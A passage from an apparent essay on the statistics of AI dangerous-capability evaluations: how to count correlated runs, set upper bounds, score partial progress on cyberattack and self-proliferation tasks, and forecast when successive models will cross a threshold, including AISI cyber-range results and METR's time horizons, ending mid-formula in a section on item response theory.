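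A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents run up to 64 times on each question of a test that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for 16 models run five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

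Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent would have produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their answers less random, so repetition might help more at higher temperatures. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times, enough to estimate the correlation, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. In a similar example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with 4 runs each can have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

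Different tasks can also resemble each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied a mathematics benchmark whose problems are variations on templates. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Evaluators have to measure this effect because they can't guess its size from the design of a suite.

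What counts as one trial matters for human testers too. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition would need a different tester or a fresh start.

If every run fails, the data can't reveal the correlation, because there is no variation to measure. The bound then depends on what the evaluator assumes. For 20 tasks with 10 failed runs each:

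| How the evaluator counts the 200 failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| As 200 independent trials | 1.5% |
| With a beta-binomial model and a correlation of 0.5 | 5.0% |
| As 36 independent trials | 7.9% |
| As 20 trials, one per task | 13.9% |

The beta-binomial model lets the success rate differ from task to task. Kaur prefers such models to putting the effective sample size into the zero-success formula, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no successes. But the 5.0% figure depends on the assumed correlation and spread of difficulty. If the evaluator has no earlier results to support those assumptions, the safe choice is to count tasks, because the 13.9% bound holds for any within-task correlation as long as the tasks are independent.

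### Intervals for small suites

The standard-error formula for the 200-task suite relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. The formula fails badly when a model solves no tasks, because the standard error is then zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point, implying that the model could never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate rate instead of the observed one, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics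 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every simulation. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Both recommendations are sound for general use, but a rule-out test has a more specific requirement. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator who wants to limit the chance of clearing a dangerous model needs the error rate to hold at the threshold itself, which may be close to zero. Here the methods differ:

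| Method | 95% upper bound after 10 failures in 10 | Failures in a row needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1 |
| Wilson, one-sided | 21% | 52 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 24% | 58 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 26% | 59 |

A model with a true success rate of 5% fails 52 times in a row 6.9% of the time, so an evaluator who ruled out a 5% rate on that result, as the Wilson bound allows, would exceed the 5% error rate. The exact method's upper bound is the highest success rate at which results this low would still occur 5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method too cautious for everyday use, but in a rule-out test that caution reduces the risk of wrongly declaring a model below the threshold.

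All four methods assume independent trials. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included how the tasks were grouped gave accurate intervals for small suites of related tasks. Qiu widened the ordinary intervals using correlations estimated from earlier results, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on the average success rate. A developer that has run the same suite on previous models already has the data to estimate these correlations.

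### Stopping early, and testing several capabilities

An evaluator who sees one success in a 59-trial test may want to extend it, because a fixed test of 93 trials can allow one success. The evaluator then runs 34 more trials and clears the model if it fails all of them. Either test alone has a 5% error rate, but this procedure clears a model whose true success rate is at the 5% threshold 7.5% of the time. A second extension, to 124 trials with two successes allowed, raises this to about 9%.

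Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which allows repeated checks. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far for a safe model by their probability for a dangerous one. If "safe" means a success rate of 1% and "dangerous" means 5%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. For a model at the 5% threshold, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator can therefore check the ratio after every trial and clear the model as soon as it reaches 20.

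That takes 73 failures in a row, and each success adds about 39 more. The evaluator can also stop without clearing the model if the ratio falls to 0.1. With these rules, the test would clear a model with a true rate of 1% about 95% of the time and need roughly 110 trials on average. A fixed test of 153 trials with three successes allowed would clear it 93% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The evaluator must run the tasks in random order, because a series of hard tasks at the start would clear the model too soon.

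*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers more flexible audits, in which testers choose each new test based on earlier results and stop whenever they like. *CELEUS* (2026) stops an evaluation once its interval for the score is narrow enough. Its intervals missed the true score less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

Testing several capabilities creates more chances to clear a dangerous model by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of capabilities. With four capabilities, each test has an error rate of 1.25%, and showing that a model is below a 5% threshold takes 86 trials with no successes instead of 59. The Simes correction, which is less strict, ranks the *p*-values and compares the smallest with the strictest cut-off, the next with a looser one, and so on. *On the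 false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) notes that the Simes test stays within its error rate when no results are negatively correlated, but can exceed it when some are.

Whether an evaluator needs a correction depends on the claim. A developer needs one if it announces a separate verdict for each capability and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is a false clearance. If it releases a model only when all four tests clear it, each test can keep its 5% error rate, because a model with a dangerous capability is released only if the test for that capability wrongly clears it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This rule produces more false alarms, since four independent tests with 80% power would all clear a safe model only 41% of the time. The Simes test alone cannot show that all four capabilities are below their thresholds, because rejecting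 its null hypothesis shows only that at least one is.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

The required sample size depends heavily on the question being tested. Kaur's July 2026 analysis of eight safety suites calculates each suite's power to detect that a new model has halved the rate of harmful output, from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power in a one-sided test would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models. The earlier figure of about 4,700 was for a two-sided test.

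The same suites work much better for putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

Comparing 299 prompts with 3,679 exaggerates the difference, however, because the smaller figure does not account for power. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would give no harmful responses to 299 prompts only 22% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 2,000 prompts to clear that model against a 1% threshold with 80% power. Bounding one model still takes far fewer prompts than comparing two, which requires 3,679 for each, but the difference is smaller than a factor of twelve.

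These figures are for harm rates, not capabilities. Kaur assumed the rates instead of measuring them, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be able to carry them out if someone removes its safeguards. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, but the sample sizes depend on the threshold. Ruling out a 50% success rate for a model whose true rate is 40% takes about 150 independent tasks for 80% power, far fewer than are needed to rule out a rare harm.

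A bound on capability also applies only to similar tasks and to the elicitation the evaluator used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success proves a model has at least a certain ability, but failure can't establish the most it could do in the real world. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) likewise treats evaluations as estimates of a lower bound on danger, which will be too low if the tests are insensitive. AISI accepts the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous when its capabilities are low enough, but advises less confidence in that argument as results approach a threshold.

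Within those limits, using a threshold loses no statistical power when the only question is whether one model's success rate is below it. If trials are independent and equally difficult, counting successes and comparing the count with a cut-off has at least as much power to show that the success rate is below *p*<sub>0</sub> as any other test with the same error rate.

Having too few independent tasks is a much bigger problem. With 200 independent tasks, the rule-out test clears a model with a true success rate of 40% about 86% of the time. If the 200 results come from 20 tasks with a within-task correlation of 0.5, a test correctly adjusted for this correlation clears the same model only about a third of the time. An evaluator who ignores the correlation and keeps the cut-off at 87 successes would clear a model exactly at the 50% threshold about 23% of the time instead of 5%. Using more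 independent tasks would reduce both problems, but reporting "43%" instead of "below the threshold" would not fix either.

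## Scoring partial progress within tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build and run, so an evaluator can't always add more of them. It is cheaper to record more from each run. Gekker and colleagues recommend building checkpoints into a task, because a model that gets 90% of a process right but fails at the last step scores zero under pass/fail scoring.

Which score to use depends on the threat. Full completion matters most if the model might attack on its own, but the share of sub-tasks it can do may matter more if it might help a human attacker, because the human can do the rest.

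### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task requires a model to complete ten steps in order, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of full success is *p*<sup>10</sup>. An evaluator can also count the steps a run completes before its first failure, or start the model at each step from a prepared state and count the steps it passes.

| Success rate per step | Full success | Average steps completed per run | Average steps passed from prepared states |
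|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 2.3 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3.6 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.9 | 9 of 10 |

The last column rises by one step each time, while full success rises by 8 points and then by 24. All three models fall below a threshold of 50% full success, so the verdict for each is "not crossed". The verdict changes once the success rate per step reaches about 93%, which would look like a sudden jump to anyone who had followed only the verdicts.

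Partial scores can also reduce the number of runs needed. Telling the 0.7 model from the 0.8 model with 80% power takes roughly 155 runs of each if the evaluator records only full success, but about 80 if the evaluator also records where each run failed. Between the 0.8 and 0.9 models, the reduction is only from 44 runs to 39. Partial scores therefore help most when full success is rare, much as a cut-off on normally distributed scores loses the most power when few subjects pass it. The calculation assumes that all ten steps are equally hard, which is rarely true of real tasks.

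### The debate over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were found in larger language models but not in smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability that followed the same pattern would arrive without warning.

In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. Most of the reported cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, its chance of getting a long sum entirely right follows the pattern in the full-success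 column above. When the three researchers rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of edits needed to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with model size. On larger test sets, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums also got a few of them right.

The same thing can happen with agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note that one mistake can make a run fail, so a slightly lower error rate can greatly raise the success rate.

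Wei answered that exact match is often what people care about, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. This is fair and applies to dangerous capabilities too, since an attack that almost works may do no harm. A smooth measure that researchers find after a jump can explain it, but evaluators get a warning only if they were already using that measure.

Later work found that some jumps remain when continuous scores are used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even when measured with continuous scores. A late jump in a verdict may therefore come from the scoring or from the model, and an evaluator needs partial scores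 from before the jump to tell which.

### Estimating full success from milestones

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used partial scores in 2024 to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. Their tasks tested self-proliferation, which includes an AI agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. They divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and ran it ten times there. The estimate for the whole task is a product:

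P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one of Phuong and colleagues' results. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From those 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of full success. If a model had instead failed 40 complete attempts, the same kind of Bayesian bound would be about 1 in 12.

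The much tighter bound comes from multiplying four small probabilities, which is valid only if the agent has to pass every milestone and passing one doesn't make it more likely to pass the others. Suppose the agent finds an approach that passes all four milestones on one attempt in ten, and otherwise passes none. It then passes each milestone 10% of the time, so multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the true rate of passing all four is 1 in 10.

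The bound also covers only one attempt at the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones the agent could make before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of full success was below 1%. The agent could make 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. The second case is often closer to a real cyberattack, because a stolen password usually still works after the attacker's next step fails.

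Højmark and colleagues tested how well milestone estimates predict full success. They chose ten tasks in which each subtask depended on the previous one, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo on easier tasks, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times at each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval excluded the observed success rate on one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer as successful, as a real user would, the interval excluded the observed rate on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

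Milestone scoring underestimated the models because they reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks that favoured the method, so the error could be larger on open-ended work such as debugging a big program, where there are many reasonable places to start. Underestimation is dangerous in a rule-out test because evaluators could wrongly conclude that a model lacks the capability.

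Evaluators can partly fix this by giving credit for other routes. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, instructs a judge model to accept a correct intermediate value whatever method produced it. If a run reaches a late milestone, the judge can also infer that it reached the earlier ones that milestone depends on. This makes the partial score fairer, but the inferred milestones aren't evidence that every successful run has to pass through them.

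Prepared states are another source of error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step by running a system on a random sample of steps. This works well there because the correct input and answer for every step are known in advance. In a simulated cyberattack, someone has to build each starting state by hand. They may leave the network tidier than the model would have, or omit information the model would have gathered on the way.

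### Measuring how much help a model needs

When a model can't pass even the milestones, an evaluator can measure how much help it needs. Phuong and colleagues also used a method called expert best-of-*N*. At each step the model proposes several actions, software ranks them by the probability the model gave them, and an expert chooses the first that would make progress. Choosing the action ranked *i* counts as log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, so a model that needs fewer bits is closer to succeeding alone.

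Converting the bits into a success rate gives very poor estimates. The method multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) at every step, which is one half even when the model's top choice is right (*i* = 1). A model whose top choice was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it might succeed nearly every time unaided. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, these estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the actual success rates.

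A simpler record, such as the number of hints a model needed, avoids that conversion. It can still mislead if experts differ in how readily they step in, or if a hint also solves a later problem that the model couldn't have solved on its own. To compare models, evaluators would need to write the hints in advance and give them in a fixed order.

### Rubrics and answer probabilities

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and an expert or a judge model gives points for each item found in the answer. It suits work with no single correct answer, such as a laboratory plan. But a total treats the points as interchangeable. A plan that earns 18 of 20 points, losing two for omitting a step the procedure can't work without, would outscore a rougher plan that earns 14 points and does work. Marking essential items and reporting them separately from the total reduces this problem.

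Graders add error to the scores. If a strict grader marks one model's answers and a lenient grader marks the next model's, the scores can show an apparent gain. The same graders should therefore mark both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Two correct answers can reflect different levels of understanding. Gekker and colleagues note that a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, by eliminating the wrong options or by understanding every option.

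For questions with a known answer, an evaluator can record the probability the model assigns to that answer. If that probability rises from 2% to 20% while a wrong option stays at 60%, the score shows progress even though the model still picks the wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that each step in converting the raw probability of the right answer into multiple-choice accuracy weakened the relationship with model size. Accuracy depends on how the correct option compares with a few specific wrong ones, whose probabilities also change as models grow, so predicting accuracy requires predicting those probabilities too.

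The method is also poorly suited to current dangerous-capability evaluations. Models often reason at length before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. Some tasks, such as a network attack, have no single correct text to score.

### Success rates and computing budgets

The success rate over repeated attempts is the easiest partial measure to collect. It measures reliability, which a single attempt can't show. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

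The rate also depends on when the evaluator stops each run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. No tested model finished the 32-step corporate network attack with less than 30 million tokens. A rate of zero at a small budget may therefore mean only that the runs ended too early.

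A fixed budget can also distort comparisons between models. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones did, so a low budget understates the improvement between them. It recommends plotting performance against the budget. Milestone counts should be plotted this way too, because a run that runs out of tokens at step 16 gets the same count as one that could not have gone further with more tokens.

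### AISI's network attacks

Partial scores can distinguish between models that all fail a task, as the 32-step attack shows. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. A pass/fail record would have shown ten failures for Opus 4.6, the same as for much older models such as GPT-4o, whose progress levelled off early in the attack, according to The Decoder. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs.

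Much of the difference between Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6's average of 16 came from three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. The overall averages alone could give the false impression that every Mythos Preview run got further.

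These results also allow a rough check of the ten-step model. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply full success in about 22% of runs, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 46%. The observed rates were lower, at 0% and 30%. Some steps could have been much harder than the rest, although ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

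Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Readers who saw only a "failed" result might have concluded that it was. The later version of the model completed the simulation.

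In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on AISI's hardest simulated network to date. The model has to gain control of the research section of a company's network, and AISI did not plant a weak route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Success counts can't separate the two Astra models, since both always succeeded. Time and cost can. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives these medians:

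| Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model did the same job in about 40% of the time and for about 40% of the money, so an attacker could afford more attempts.

The success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. At least part of this jump was probably real. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a second evaluator, Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But the counts don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) repeats AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens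 or different prompting.

Zero Energy also shows why milestones get harder to define as tests become more realistic. Designers can list the steps of a route they planted, but without one they have to guess which intermediate achievements matter, such as taking over a first machine or obtaining an administrator's password. A model may get in without achieving any of them.

### When one missing step blocks the harm

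The main objection to partial scores is that they may be a poor measure of harm. On the ten-step task, for example, one model might pass each step 90% of the time, while another passes nine of the steps 99% of the time and can't do the tenth at all. Their average scores per step are 90% and 89%, but the first model completes the task 35% of the time and the second never does.

The second model is also the one whose next version could suddenly start completing the full task. If that version learns the missing step and passes it 99% of the time, the full success rate rises from zero to 90%, while the average score per step rises by only ten points. Evaluators should therefore report the result for each step and pay most attention to the weakest, which the average hides. The second model is already dangerous if an attacker could get help with the missing step from a person or another tool.

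In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind map each capability threshold to a measurable score and propose preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when models will reach the threshold. This plan depends on scores that rise before models get there. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities don't make large jumps without large increases in computing power or research effort. Even if they are right about general capabilities, success on a particular task can still jump when a model acquires one missing skill.

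A developer can test whether partial scores give useful warning by checking whether they predicted full success in later models. Højmark and colleagues instead compared milestone scores with the same model's full success. The results on AISI's 32-step attack are encouraging, because the best model that hadn't finished it got halfway through on average before the next model succeeded, but they cover only one task and a few models.

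A developer with many tasks can run a better test as soon as its next model arrives. In the cyber suite, the 45% model left 110 tasks unsolved. Suppose it passed at least half of the milestones on 55 of them and fewer on the other 55. The developer records this split before testing the successor. If the successor solves 22 tasks in the first group (40%) and 8 in the second (15%), the difference is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 41 if the tasks are independent. The milestones would then have predicted which tasks the successor was more likely to solve. If the successor solved about the same number in each group, the developer would have little reason to treat those milestones as a warning.

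## Analysing scores across successive models

Keeping scores also lets a developer forecast how the next model will do. Suppose another developer has tested four releases, six months apart, on 200 cyber tasks. The releases solved 12%, 21%, 33% and 41%, in that order. The threshold is 50%, so all four were recorded as "not crossed". The developer now wants to know how likely the fifth release is to cross it.

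### Forecasting the fifth release

An analyst who has only the pass/fail verdicts could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next release crosses the threshold. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the rule gives the probability of success in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If none of four releases has crossed, that is 1/6, or about 17%. The rule assumes that every release has the same chance of crossing. If models keep improving, a sensible analyst would choose a higher figure, but couldn't tell from the verdicts how much higher.

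With the scores, the analyst can fit a straight line:

1. Number the releases 1 to 4. The average release number is 2.5 and the average score is 26.75.
2. The slope is Σ(*x* − 2.5)(*y* − 26.75)/Σ(*x* − 2.5)² = 49.5/5 = 9.9 points per release.
3. The prediction for release 5 is 26.75 + 9.9 × 2.5 = 51.5.
4. The four scores miss the line by 0.1, −0.8, 1.3 and −0.6 points. The squares of these residuals add up to 2.7. Dividing by 2 (four scores, minus the two quantities estimated from them) and taking the square root gives a residual standard deviation of 1.16 points.
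5. The standard error of the prediction is 1.16 × √(1 + 1/4 + 2.5²/5) = 1.84 points. The three terms under the root are for the new model's own departure from the line, the uncertainty in the line's height and the uncertainty in its slope.
6. With two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side, from about 44 to 59. The threshold is 0.82 standard errors below the prediction, which gives a 75% chance of crossing.

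This assumes that the trend continues in a straight line, that departures from it are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and that the developer tests the fifth model in the same way after the same gap.

The scores also lie closer to the line than expected. If the developer drew 200 fresh tasks for each model, sampling error alone would be 2 to 3.5 points per score, so the residual standard deviation of 1.16 is partly luck. A fit this close would occur about one time in seven. Using the expected sampling errors instead of the residual standard deviation widens the interval and lowers the chance of crossing to 61%. Reusing the same tasks for every model would remove part of that error, because an unusually easy set raises every model's score.

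A straight line also can't continue forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. The usual remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper limit. That line predicts 57%.

| What the analyst uses | Prediction for release 5 | 95% interval | Chance of crossing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, with Laplace's rule | – | – | 17% |
| Scores, straight line | 51.5% | 44–59% | 75% |
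| Scores, straight line, sampling error of fresh tasks | 51.5% | 41–62% | 61% |
| Scores, straight line in log-odds | 57% | 37–75% | 86% |

Four scores are too few to show which of the last three rows is best. Any of those rows would justify preparing safeguards now, while a one-in-six chance might not.

### Detecting a change of pace

Scores are much less useful for telling whether progress has sped up. Suppose a developer has eight releases and suspects that the pace changed after the fourth. The analyst fits a line with a bend in it:

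score = *a* + *bx* + *c* × max(0, *x* − 4) + error.

Here *b* is the old slope, *c* is the change in slope, and the errors have standard deviation *σ*. A single straight line can fit most of the bend, so the estimate of *c* is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.62*σ*. A one-sided test for acceleration at the 5% level has 80% power when *c* is 1.8*σ* per release, or about 2.9 standard errors. A test for a change in either direction has the same power when the change is 2.2*σ* per release.

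If models typically depart from the trend by 4 points, the slope has to increase by about 7 points per release, for example from 10 to about 17, for a developer to have a good chance of noticing. The calculation also assumes the analyst knew when the change happened. Searching for the most convincing date makes false alarms more common, and correcting for the search reduces power.

More tasks would not help much. The departures from the trend combine measurement error, which shrinks as the suite grows, with real variation between releases, which doesn't. One model may have had an unusually good training run, for example, or been a minor update. Suppose that real variation is 4 points and the models solve about 30% of the tasks:

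| Tasks in the suite | Total departure from the trend (*σ*) | Slope change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.1 points | 9.3 points per release |
| 2,000 | 4.1 points | 7.4 points per release |
| Unlimited | 4 points | 7.2 points per release |

Adding releases helps far more. With sixteen releases and a change after the eighth, the smallest detectable change falls from 1.8*σ* to about 0.6*σ* per release. Testing several snapshots of one model isn't a substitute, because the snapshots share whatever made that model unusually strong or weak.

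Eight verdicts of "not crossed" have no power to detect acceleration. The scores from the same eight releases have some power, but a developer using them could easily miss a 50% increase in pace.

### First-crossing dates

The closest AI equivalent of a time-to-event endpoint is the date a developer's models first cross a score threshold. Each developer provides only one such date per threshold, and it is known only to within the gap between two releases. If release 4 scored below the threshold and release 5, six months later, scored above it, the developer became able to build a model that crosses the threshold at some point in those six months.

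There are far too few developers to compare how soon they cross a threshold the way a drug trial compares how soon patients reach an event. By the log-rank formula used to plan Generation Study 1, it would take about 65 crossings to detect that one group of developers crosses the threshold at twice the rate of another, assuming groups of equal size and a two-sided test at the 5% level. Even with that many crossings, the comparison would lack a trial's random assignment.

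First-crossing dates also tend to be too early when a developer tests many models near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and four successive models with true success rates of 46%, 47%, 48% and 49% each take 200 fresh tasks. The chance that at least one scores 50% or more is about 70%, so the developer would usually record a crossing that hadn't happened.

Using many thresholds would reduce these problems. Recording when models first passed 10%, 20%, 30% and so on would give a rough history of the scores, but keeping the scores themselves would be simpler.

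### METR's time horizon

The quality of a straight-line forecast depends on the scale it uses, as the gap between 51.5% and 57% showed. In its March 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, METR called for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" metric of dangerous capabilities instead of a single threshold. METR said such a metric lets developers forecast progress, quantify their safety margin and see how soon they will need safeguards.

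METR's proposed score sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get *L*, which gives a horizon of 4<sup>*L*</sup>/60 hours. For example, a model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the lowest five levels, and zero above, has *L* = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Because every level has the same weight, adding easy tasks shouldn't change the expected score. METR acknowledged that human working time is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model, and that it hadn't checked whether the score rises smoothly with computing power.

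METR now calculates the horizon with a fitted curve. Its evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it, and run the model six times on each task. They then fit a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.6, the model should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes.

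The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the model works. It also averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

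METR scores each run as pass or fail, so its time horizon is a continuous score built from dichotomised results. Combining tasks of many lengths recovers a lot of information, but it doesn't show how far a failed run got.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR's figures imply that the horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every 4.3 months, so the interval for one model can span more than four months of progress in each direction. The ratio between the horizons of two models that took the same tasks is more precise.

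The uncertainty grows when a model solves nearly every task. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

Tasks provide the most information about the horizon when the model solves them about half the time. For a logistic curve of known steepness, the information from a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate, so a task with a 98% success rate provides 8% as much as one with a 50% rate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.6 had a 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes. By this formula, those 82 tasks together provide about as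 much information as six tasks with a 50% success rate. The post argues that they add practically nothing and urges METR to build more long tasks.

Easy tasks can still distort the result. METR found that its curve is very sensitive to failures on them. Even a few make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An error like that matters more for a trend than for a single model, because an overestimate that grows with ability makes progress look faster than it is.

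### Combining benchmarks by item response theory

Few suites can test both a model from 2023 and one from 2026, so a long series usually has to combine several. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* solves a task is

P(success) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

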